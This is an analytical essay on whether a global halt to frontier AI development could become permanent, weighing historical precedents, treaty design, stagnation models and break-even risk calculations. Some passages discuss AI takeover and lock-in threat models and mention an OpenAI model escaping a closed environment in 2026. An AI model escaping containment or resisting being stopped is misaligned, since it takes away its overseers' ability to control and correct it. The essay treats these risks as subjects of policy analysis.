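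The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the American lead is large enough to make this objection fairly weak. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. That is a fair question, because competition is only an argument against stopping alone.

A treaty would reduce the competition but create an incentive to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Even a false suspicion could end an AI treaty if it led one side to restart first. The risk also grows with the number of countries that could break the treaty. If two governments each have a 2.5 percent chance of breaking it in a given year, it has about a 5 percent chance of ending that year. With ten such governments, the chance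 is about 22 percent.

Public demand would also work against a long halt. Voters who are worried about AI today may feel differently after twenty years of slow growth, especially if they are ill and think better AI could help them. But people notice losing something much more than never having had it, so a halt that left existing models running would probably meet less resistance than one that took them away.

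### Precedents

Molecular biologists stopped some of their own research in July 1974. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The letter also called for a conference to decide what to do next. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and the scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments. The pause lasted only seven months because the people who had stopped wanted to start again, had a date for discussing it, and could describe what safe work would look like.

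AI researchers also want to continue, and some of them raised the alarm themselves. But Berg's colleagues belonged to a small profession with little money at stake, and they could test their safety measures on bacteria weakened so they would die outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how to weaken a superintelligence and still learn how the full-strength version would behave.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. Officials said the pause would last until they adopted a new policy. They lifted it just over three years later, in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such research. In the meantime they exempted about half of the affected projects. The pause is an example of a long halt that ended once the government met its own condition. However, the government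 could meet that condition alone, which would not be true of an international AI treaty. It also controlled most of the funding, whereas private companies pay for frontier AI. The dispute later resumed, and an executive order imposed another pause in May 2025.

Supersonic flight is a better precedent for people who fear a permanent halt. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of noise. President Trump ordered the aviation authority to repeal the ban in June 2025, 52 years later. The ban lasted partly because it limited speed instead of noise. A company that built a quieter supersonic aircraft would still have needed special permission to fly it, so companies had little reason to develop one. An AI halt could prolong itself in the same way if it banned the experiments needed to show that AI had become safe.

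However, supersonic travel was expensive and saved passengers only a few hours. They could take an ordinary plane instead, and no country became militarily weaker by leaving the technology to others. The American ban could also damage the industry worldwide because the United States was an important market. AI developers, by contrast, have customers around the world, and governments consider their work vital to national power.

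Nuclear power has more in common with AI, since people feared a catastrophe, the technology had military uses, and it promised cheap energy for everyone. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. California did not control that decision, and the ban was still in force nearly fifty years later because the federal government never opened a permanent site for the waste.

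Other nuclear bans have depended more on energy prices. Belgium decided in 2003 to close all its reactors, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce, it kept two of them open and then repealed the law in May 2025. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 after only a few months' delay, despite the same shortage. Both countries could burn other fuels or import electricity, and China and others kept building reactors. National bans on AI would probably similarly move the work elsewhere. A worldwide ban on AI would have no precedent in nuclear power.

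The limits on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos and so of their descendants, come closest to a worldwide halt. Scientists at an international summit in December 2015 said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create children until it was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. The superintelligence statement sets a very similar condition. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored the summit's condition and announced the birth of edited twins in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the scandal strengthened the limits. Another summit concluded in 2023 that the technique was still unacceptable, and in 2025 several scientific organisations asked for the limits to last another ten years.

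The stigma Bostrom describes exists in genome editing, but few parents need the technique, because most who carry a serious genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. He Jiankui's experiment also gave China no advantage over other countries. If a secret AI project succeeded, however, its owner might gain so much that other countries would restart their own projects rather than imprison the people responsible.

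### The chance of a very long halt

A technology can stay banned for decades when it has good substitutes and few people lose much from the ban. Advanced AI has powerful supporters and, at least in military use, no good substitute, so an AI halt is more likely to end early than most of these bans. But the precedents are a small sample, and people tend to remember the bans that lasted.

The next table shows how often a halt would have to face serious pressure to end before a century-long one became unlikely:

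| Yearly chance that the halt ends | Average length | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 11% | Practically none |
| 5% | 20 years | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 95% | 61% |

Nobody knows which row applies, and this uncertainty makes a very long halt more likely than the average yearly chance of ending would suggest. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a halt is fragile and a 10 percent chance that it is entrenched. A fragile halt has a 10 percent chance of ending each year, and an entrenched one has only a 0.5 percent chance. The halt would then have about a 6 percent chance of lasting a century, almost entirely because it might be entrenched. If it survived for 50 years, the chance that it was entrenched would have risen from 10 to 94 percent.

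A few percent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that premise 4 is true under a strict worldwide treaty, and someone who takes the genome editing precedent seriously could defend a higher estimate. The chance is close to zero for a halt by one country or company. Premise 4 is therefore probably false for any particular halt, but the designers of a worldwide treaty would still need to consider it.

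### Rules that limit a halt's length

What happens when governments can't agree may matter more than anything else in the treaty. Suppose that ten governments vote each year, and each has an 80 percent chance of supporting whatever motion is on the table. All ten would agree only about 11 percent of the time. If the halt continues until everyone votes to lift it, it has an 89 percent chance of surviving the year. If it ends unless everyone votes to extend it, the chance is 11 percent. (Real governments influence each other, so the difference would be smaller.)

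A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless it is renewed, so supporters of an AI halt would have to win a renewal to continue it. Such a clause doesn't always keep a measure temporary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. In the United States, Congress has blocked applications to create edited babies since 2015 through a clause in the yearly spending law, which it has kept renewing as part of a much larger bill. When a House subcommittee left the clause out in 2019, the full committee put it back within weeks. A separate vote on renewing an AI halt would give opponents a better chance of ending it.

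An end date can also make a halt less safe. Companies that know the date can buy chips in advance and start racing as soon as the halt ends, whether or not researchers have solved the safety problems. Ending the halt only when a condition is met avoids this but leaves its length open. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an example in which regulators cap the danger from AI at about 1 percent a month. Developers would first have to make the most advanced model in the scenario about 57 times safer. With all their computing power devoted to safety research, this would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes. If safety research were a tenth as productive, it would take more than 14 years. Regulators can promise a limit on danger or on delay, but they can promise both only if they know safety research is productive enough.

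A condition for ending a halt should at least be measurable and achievable during the halt. The speed limit on aircraft ruled out quieter supersonic designs that a noise limit would have allowed. "Broad scientific consensus" is hard to measure, and a minority of scientists might be able to withhold it forever. Tests run by independent assessors would be clearer, although nobody has yet devised tests that could show a superintelligence to be safe. If that remains impossible, even a well-written condition would make the halt permanent.

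Exempting safety research makes developers more likely to meet the condition eventually, since they need fairly capable models to learn from. It also gives cheats an excuse, because an experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable. Inspectors could limit the size of exempt projects, which is roughly how Anthropic's delay works, but useful safety research may need large models.

Exempting existing systems would make a halt last longer. Under the inference-only proposal, today's AI would stay in use, so people would give up much less each year and tolerate the halt more easily. Factories would spend years making chips unsuited to training, and the customers who might have demanded an end to the halt would already have most of what they wanted.

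## Whether stagnation can be reversed, compared with AI failure

A long halt, like a failure of advanced AI, does lasting damage only if people can't later make up for what they lost. The comparison between the two depends on how likely recovery is from each, how long it would take, and what would stay lost.

A rough formula combines the answers. The share of humanity's future that remains is:

p · e^(−bT) · (1 − ℓ)

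Here p is the chance that recovery is possible, T is the number of years it takes, b is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends everything in the meantime, and ℓ is the share of value that recovery can't bring back.

Suppose stagnation has an 80 percent chance of ending after 300 years. On the impersonal view, the lost centuries hardly count, so ℓ is close to zero. At Stern's background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, about 59 percent of the future's value remains. At the specialists' 0.02 percent, about 75 percent remains. For extinction, p is zero, so none of the future's value remains.

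### Which losses are final

The entries in this table are judgements, and the rest of the section gives the reasons for the less obvious ones:

| Outcome | Chance of recovery | Time needed | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | None | – | Everything people would have done |
| People permanently lose control to AI | None, by definition | – | Anything the AI systems don't preserve |
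| AI entrenches a tyranny | Very low if it covers the world, fair if rivals survive | Decades to forever | The lives lived under it |
| An AI disaster that people contain | High | Years to decades | The dead |
| A halt that governments later lift | Very high | Years | People who died waiting |
| A fade over centuries | Probably better than even | Centuries | People never born, and anything a war or pandemic destroys meanwhile |
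| A decline in which knowledge is lost | Lower, and falling with time | Centuries or longer | The same, plus skills nobody rediscovers |

Even human extinction might not end intelligent life on Earth. According to MacAskill's long online *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, estimates of when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated range from about 6 to 12 million years ago. Earth may stay habitable for another 500 million years or more, so another species might have time to develop a civilisation. But nobody knows how likely that is, and if AI had killed everyone, the AI would probably still exist.

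Losing control to AI might not end civilisation, since AI systems could carry on a civilisation of their own. MacAskill therefore gives separate estimates for the two risks: about 3 percent this century for a takeover by misaligned AI, and between 0.1 and 1 percent for the end of civilisation from other causes. How much of value survived a takeover would depend on what the AI systems did afterwards. Some losses of control would be temporary. After one of its models escaped a closed environment in 2026, OpenAI could still stop its training runs. Stopping a system that planned better than the people trying to stop it would be much harder.

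Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, armies changed sides or other countries defeated them. AI soldiers and police might never change sides, and a ruler could leave instructions for AI systems to follow after his death. Only defeat from outside would then remain, and that requires countries the regime doesn't control. MacAskill worries more about bad human values becoming permanent than about misaligned AI. He puts the chance that some values get locked in this century above 10 percent, though this could happen without a tyranny or a single set of values.

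Schliesser objects that the argument for very long lock-in assumes an unlikely degree of cooperation. MacAskill relies on a paper in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself, after which it could pursue its aims for millions of years. Schliesser calls this close to assuming world peace. The objection is a good reason to doubt that governments would create such an institution by agreement, but a weaker reason to doubt that one country with far better AI could impose its rule on the others.

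People could probably recover from a disaster they managed to contain. Hiroshima had between 255,000 and 343,000 inhabitants before the atomic bomb, depending on the estimate, and 357,000 by 1955. But the rest of Japan could help rebuild it, whereas a worldwide disaster would leave no undamaged region to send help. Even if a catastrophe returned the world to preindustrial technology, MacAskill thinks civilisation would have at least a 95 percent chance of recovering with the natural resources available today.

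A contained AI disaster may well be easier to recover from than a long decline in knowledge. But extinction or a permanent loss of control would rule out recovery immediately, while people living through stagnation could keep trying to end it. Anyone who argues that stagnation is just as final needs to give a reason to think these attempts would keep failing.

### Jones's point of no return

Jones gives one such reason in the fuller version of his model, where parents divide their time between working and raising children. They care about their descendants but don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. In his calibration, people spend an eighth of their time raising children, and the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year.

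A government could correct this, for example by subsidising parents. Under the best policy, people would eventually spend 46 percent of their time raising children. The population would grow by 1.16 percent a year, which corresponds to about three births per woman, and income per person would grow by 0.43 percent a year indefinitely.

This works only if the government acts soon enough. As the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, each additional person's ideas add less to what people already know. Eventually those ideas are worth too little to justify the time needed to raise more children. From then on, even under the best policy, the population vanishes and living standards level off. In Jones's calibration, this point of no return comes when TFP growth has fallen to 0.1 percent a year. The population might keep growing for a while after that under the best policy, but once it begins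 to shrink, incomes rise only another 31 percent before leveling off.

His equation (24) shows how quickly an economy approaches the point:

ẋ = β − λnx

In this equation, x is knowledge relative to population, A^β/N^λ, and ẋ is how much x rises each year. The population growth rate is n, which is negative if the population shrinks. Jones chooses units in which TFP growth is 1/x, so x is 100 when TFP grows by 1 percent a year and about 1,020 at the point of no return.

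With β at 2, λ at 0.75 and the population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year, the equation becomes ẋ = 2 + 0.00375x. Solving it for the time to reach 1,020 from a starting value x₀ gives:

t = ln((1,020 + 533)/(x₀ + 533)) / 0.00375

The result is about 240 years if TFP growth starts at 1 percent, and about 260 years if it starts at 2 percent. These figures are arithmetic from Jones's equation and not results that he reports. The same arithmetic shows how far the economy would move during a halt, if nothing else changed:

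| | TFP growth starts at 1% | TFP growth starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 0.81% | 1.38% |
| After 20 years | 0.67% | 1.05% |
| After 50 years | 0.43% | 0.59% |
| Time until growth reaches 0.1% | 240 years | 260 years |

A 10-year halt would use up about 4 percent of the time available, and a 50-year halt about a fifth. Even without a halt, much of the slowdown in the table would happen if AI added little to research. If population fell faster, at 1 percent a year, TFP growth would drop from 1 to 0.1 percent sooner, in about 170 years. The point of no return might also change in that case, because it depends on how much parents want children.

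The name "point of no return" also overstates what the model shows. In the model, people could still have more children after that point and restart growth, but by Jones's standard the result would not be worth the effort. That standard is the welfare of a family that discounts the future by about 1.1 percent a year to allow for the chance of dying. In Jones's formulas, a planner who discounted by less than about 0.98 percent a year would want the population to grow however late it was, and the trap would disappear. Jones mentions that governments may reasonably give future generations more weight than families do.

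His result is also sensitive to the calibration in the other direction. If extra consumption and extra descendants lose their value to families somewhat faster than he assumes (his parameter θ is 1.5 instead of 1), the best policy leads to an empty planet in the long run however early the government acts, so there is no point of no return.

Advanced AI would matter more than either assumption. After shrinking by 0.5 percent a year for 240 years, a population of 10 billion would still be about 3 billion, roughly the world's population in 1960, and people would be about twice as rich as when the decline began. To raise TFP growth from 0.1 percent back to 1 percent, they would need about 22 times as much research effort. In the earlier example of weak links, AI that did nine tenths of research extremely well multiplied research effort by 27, if people moved to the remaining tasks. The world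 could therefore still recover even if it lifted an AI halt after Jones's point of no return, as long as it could build the AI.

### How long stagnation might last

MacAskill is unusual in estimating the probability of stagnation. He gives a 35 percent chance that growth slows this century, "tending towards stagnation", a 30 percent chance that it speeds up, perhaps because of AI, a 25 percent chance that it continues at about its present rate, and a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe kills billions. He warns that the uncertainty is extraordinary, and says only that each probability lies between 10 and 50 percent.

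MacAskill published these estimates in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and AI has advanced very quickly since. A forecaster starting afresh would probably give more weight to faster growth. But judging a halt requires estimating the chance of stagnation if governments stop AI development. If a halt lasted all century and ruled out faster growth, and the other outcomes became proportionally more likely, the chance of stagnation would rise from 35 to 50 percent. By his estimates, most of that risk would exist even without a halt.

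Slow growth until 2100 could still end in 2150. On duration, MacAskill suggests that even someone who is 90 percent sure that stagnation would last only a couple of centuries should expect a long one on average. If the other 10 percent goes to a stagnation of 10,000 years, the average is:

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years

The average length of exposure overstates the danger, though. At Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, 1,180 years of exposure would bring a 69 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Taken separately, the two possibilities carry chances of about 18 percent and nearly 100 percent, which average only 26 percent when weighted by their probabilities. Most of the 10,000 years add almost nothing to the danger, because civilisation would almost certainly have ended before then.

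At the specialists' hazard rate, the chance would be about 12 percent, and more than two thirds of it would come from the 10,000-year case. So the danger depends heavily on whether a very long stagnation has a one-in-ten chance of happening, and there is little evidence for that figure.

### Restarting growth from one place

MacAskill's main reason for optimism is that growth needs to restart in only one country. Cultures differ and keep changing, so if one fails to support science, another may succeed. Suppose each of 20 independent societies has a 5 percent chance of restarting growth in any century. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent in the first century and 95 percent within three. If the whole world shared one culture with the same 5 percent chance, growth would have only a 14 percent chance of restarting within three centuries.

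History fits the optimistic version fairly well. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter on stagnation, describes how science flourished in the Islamic world in the eleventh century and slowed from the twelfth. Historians have blamed Mongol invasions, the crusades and a turn towards theology. Scholars elsewhere kept using algebra and the Hindu-Arabic numerals, and Europeans later built on them. Progress could continue because not every society declined at the same time.

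The world is more uniform now, and MacAskill worries that a global culture or world government that turned against science could make stagnation last much longer. Schliesser thinks MacAskill should therefore pay more attention to the institutions that keep cultures diverse. China's Hundred Schools of Thought flourished during the Warring States period, and Renaissance Italy was also inventive, divided and violent. Schliesser doesn't recommend war, and mentions other possible sources of diversity, such as free speech. This implies that governments should be able to leave a treaty halting AI, since an agency with power over all of them could suppress the exceptions that might restart growth.

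But a single dynamic society in a stagnant world would be like Switzerland in MacAskill's example, supplying all the world's new technology by itself. With λ at 0.75, a country with 1 percent of the world's researchers would produce only about 3 percent of the growth that all the world's researchers could produce together. If together they could raise TFP by 1 percent a year, that country alone would raise it by 0.03 percent.

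A single dynamic country could do more to end stagnation by attracting researchers from elsewhere or persuading other countries to copy it. If its economy grew 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, it would still take about 230 years to go from 1 percent of the world economy to half. One dynamic culture is probably enough to end stagnation only if other people join it or its members have many children.

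### High-fertility groups

The economist Robin Hanson describes how the second of these might happen. In his scenario, the world's population and economy shrink, and innovation almost stops for several centuries. Meanwhile, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, keep growing until they replace the societies around them. The population then rises, and innovation eventually resumes. Hanson allows that human-level AI might arrive first and prevent the pause.

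The arithmetic is plausible. A group of half a million people that doubled every 20 years would pass 8 billion in 280 years. Jones cites research on Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, where women had more than seven children on average. A large gap in birth rates between groups can change the make-up of a country within a few generations.

Samuel Arenberg and eight co-authors, including Geruso and Spears, replied to arguments of this kind in a 2022 research note in the journal *Demography*. They accept that children of large families tend to have larger families themselves, but they show that this isn't enough to guarantee a growing population. Some children leave the group or choose smaller families. If replacement fertility is 2.1, the number of people who keep the group's way of life rises only when:

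births per woman × share who stay > 2.1

A group with seven births per woman can still grow if up to 70 percent of its children leave, while one with three births has to keep at least 70 percent. If fertility fell to 2.4, the group would shrink even if it kept 85 percent. Arenberg and his co-authors point out that fertility has been falling in high-fertility groups too, and that some are already below replacement.

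Their reply refutes the claim that a rebound is inevitable, but a rebound is still quite likely over a long enough period, because only one group has to keep having large families and there are many candidates. However, Hanson's scenario requires the same group to maintain high fertility for nearly three centuries while it grows from a small minority into most of humanity, and no modern group has come close to doing so. Being a small minority may even help keep such a group distinct.

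More people would not necessarily mean more research, either. Many of these groups limit schooling or reject new technology, partly to keep their children from leaving. If those restrictions are why the groups stay large, loosening them to restart science may lower their fertility. The groups could also change once there was no secular society nearby to tempt their members away, and we can't predict what the Amish would believe if there were 8 billion of them.

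Growth might also return for a reason that no current model includes. Schliesser argues that even a full understanding of what caused the industrial revolution would not show that the next leap in productivity must have the same causes. He adds that small mistakes in growth models matter more in longer forecasts. Both points weaken forecasts of permanent stagnation, but they don't show that a leap will come, since the models could also be too optimistic.

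Nobody could reverse stagnation if the important discoveries ran out, because growth would end however many researchers there were. A biologist who commented on Schliesser's post doubted that even thousands of years of research would transform biology as much as the theory of evolution did. Halting AI development would be much less to blame for this kind of stagnation, because AI systems doing research would run out of discoveries too.

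### Lost skills and spent fuel

Recovery is harder if people forget what they once knew. Most written knowledge would probably survive, even after a nuclear war. MacAskill's notes cite at least 230,000 libraries in countries that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power. But people learn much of how to make things from those who already make them. For example, in the 2000s American nuclear engineers tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret warhead material last made in 1989. Few records of the process existed and almost all the experienced staff had left, so it took years to make the material again.

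An AI halt could cause a similar loss on a larger scale. If it banned the most advanced chips for 50 years, nearly everyone who had designed or made them would have retired. Their successors would have the published research and could presumably work out the rest, since the original engineers did so with less information. Relearning this might add a decade or two to the halt but would hardly make it permanent, unless the population had become too small to support a chip industry.

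Fuel matters mainly if stagnation ends in collapse. A Happier World claims that a civilisation stuck permanently with 1920s technology would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. A society stuck with today's technology would be better off, because it already has solar panels and nuclear reactors. After a collapse, though, people might need easily mined coal, and a long stagnation could use up what is left. What We Owe The Future says the chance of recovering from a fall to preindustrial technology would then drop from at least 95 percent to below 90 percent.

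MacAskill gives about a 1 percent chance that industrial civilisation will collapse this century. Combined with a 5 to 10 percent chance of never recovering, that makes the risk of losing it permanently about 0.05 to 0.1 percent. His estimate for an AI takeover is at least 30 times as high. Several centuries of stagnation could narrow the gap, because each century would bring another chance of collapse and leave less coal for rebuilding.

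### Keeping options open

A choice that can be undone has an advantage over one that can't, which economists call option value. A town that isn't sure whether to cut down an old forest can leave it standing this year and cut it down next year, but it can't do the reverse. So if the town might learn something in the meantime, waiting can be right even if cutting looks slightly better today.

Reversibility favours a halt, because governments can lift a halt but may not be able to recall a superintelligence. Bostrom includes the same idea in a version of his model where nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. The chance that launching it would be catastrophic could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, all equally likely. Developers test it each time safety research has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time. The best plan is then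 to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance.

A single test can change the risk estimate a lot. Before the test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, it falls to about 20 percent after a pass and rises to about 80 percent after a failure. These figures leave out any improvement from safety research.

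Suppose that a successful launch counts as 1, an AI catastrophe as 0, and a future without advanced AI as 0.5. Launching untested is then worth 0.5 on average, and so is never launching. Testing the system and launching only if it passes is worth:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

The chance to learn before deciding therefore adds 0.15. But it adds nothing if a future without advanced AI counts as 0. Developers would then launch even after a failed test, since a 20 percent chance of success would be better than none, and the average would again be 0.5. People who regard permanent stagnation as a total loss have much less reason to wait for test results, though they may still want to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

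Waiting can also close options. Most obviously, a halt could become a permanent ban, but it could also make AI harder to stop later. Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and decide that it was pointless, they may refuse to pause when it would help. In an extreme case, algorithms and chips could improve during the halt until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and no government could then control it. People who die during the halt lose every later option, so option value counts for less on the person-affecting view than on the impersonal one.

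A halt keeps more options open if governments preserve what they would need to end it, including trained researchers, working chip factories and a procedure for deciding when to resume. Launching AI in small steps also keeps some options open, because developers can withdraw a limited system that people don't yet depend on. Keeping options open is therefore a strong reason not to launch a superintelligence all at once, but a much weaker reason to stop work on every system more capable than today's.

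### A break-even example

Suppose that governments are considering a 20-year halt. Launching advanced AI now would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and 20 years of safety research would reduce this to 5 percent. The background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, so the world has about a 98 percent chance of getting through the 20 years. There is also a chance q that the halt becomes permanent. If permanent stagnation and an AI catastrophe both count as total losses, the halt is worthwhile when:

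0.98 × (1 − q) × 0.95 > 0.90

This holds if q is below about 3 percent. If launching now carried a 25 percent risk instead, the right-hand side would fall to 0.75, and the halt would be worthwhile if q were below about 19 percent.

Both limits assume that nothing good can happen in a stagnant future and that no loss is ever recovered. The next table relaxes one assumption at a time:

| What counts as lost | Highest acceptable q if AI risk falls from 10% to 5% | Highest acceptable q if AI risk falls from 25% to 5% |
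|---|---|---|
| Everything, in both cases | 3% | 19% |
| Permanent stagnation loses only half the value | 7% | 41% |
| Permanent stagnation loses only a tenth | 64% | Any |
| Half of the seemingly permanent halts end after 500 years | 5% | 28% |
| Civilisation fully recovers from half of AI catastrophes | 0.6% | 8% |

Someone who thinks a comfortable plateau would be nearly as good as continued progress should accept a halt in almost all these cases. Possible recovery after 500 years makes less difference, because the world would have about a 40 percent chance of some other catastrophe during the wait. At the specialists' lower hazard, both the 20-year halt and the longer wait would be safer, and the limits in that row would rise to about 9 and 38 percent.

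The last row weakens the case for a halt. If civilisation would recover from half of the feared AI failures, a halt prevents only half as much permanent loss, while the risk that the halt itself becomes permanent stays the same. It is therefore inconsistent to treat every AI catastrophe as permanent while assuming that stagnation always ends, or the other way round.

A strict worldwide treaty might have a few percent chance of lasting a century, as estimated earlier, but most halts that long would presumably still end. If the chance of a century-long halt were 5 percent and one in five such halts never ended, q would be 1 percent. That is below the limit in every row except the last, where it is too high if the risk from AI starts at 10 percent.

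The benefit of waiting is at least as uncertain as q. If 20 years of research reduced the risk from AI only from 10 to 9 percent, the halt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to end on time, because the background hazard would add more risk than the research removed. A reduction to 8 percent would justify the halt only if q were below about 0.2 percent.
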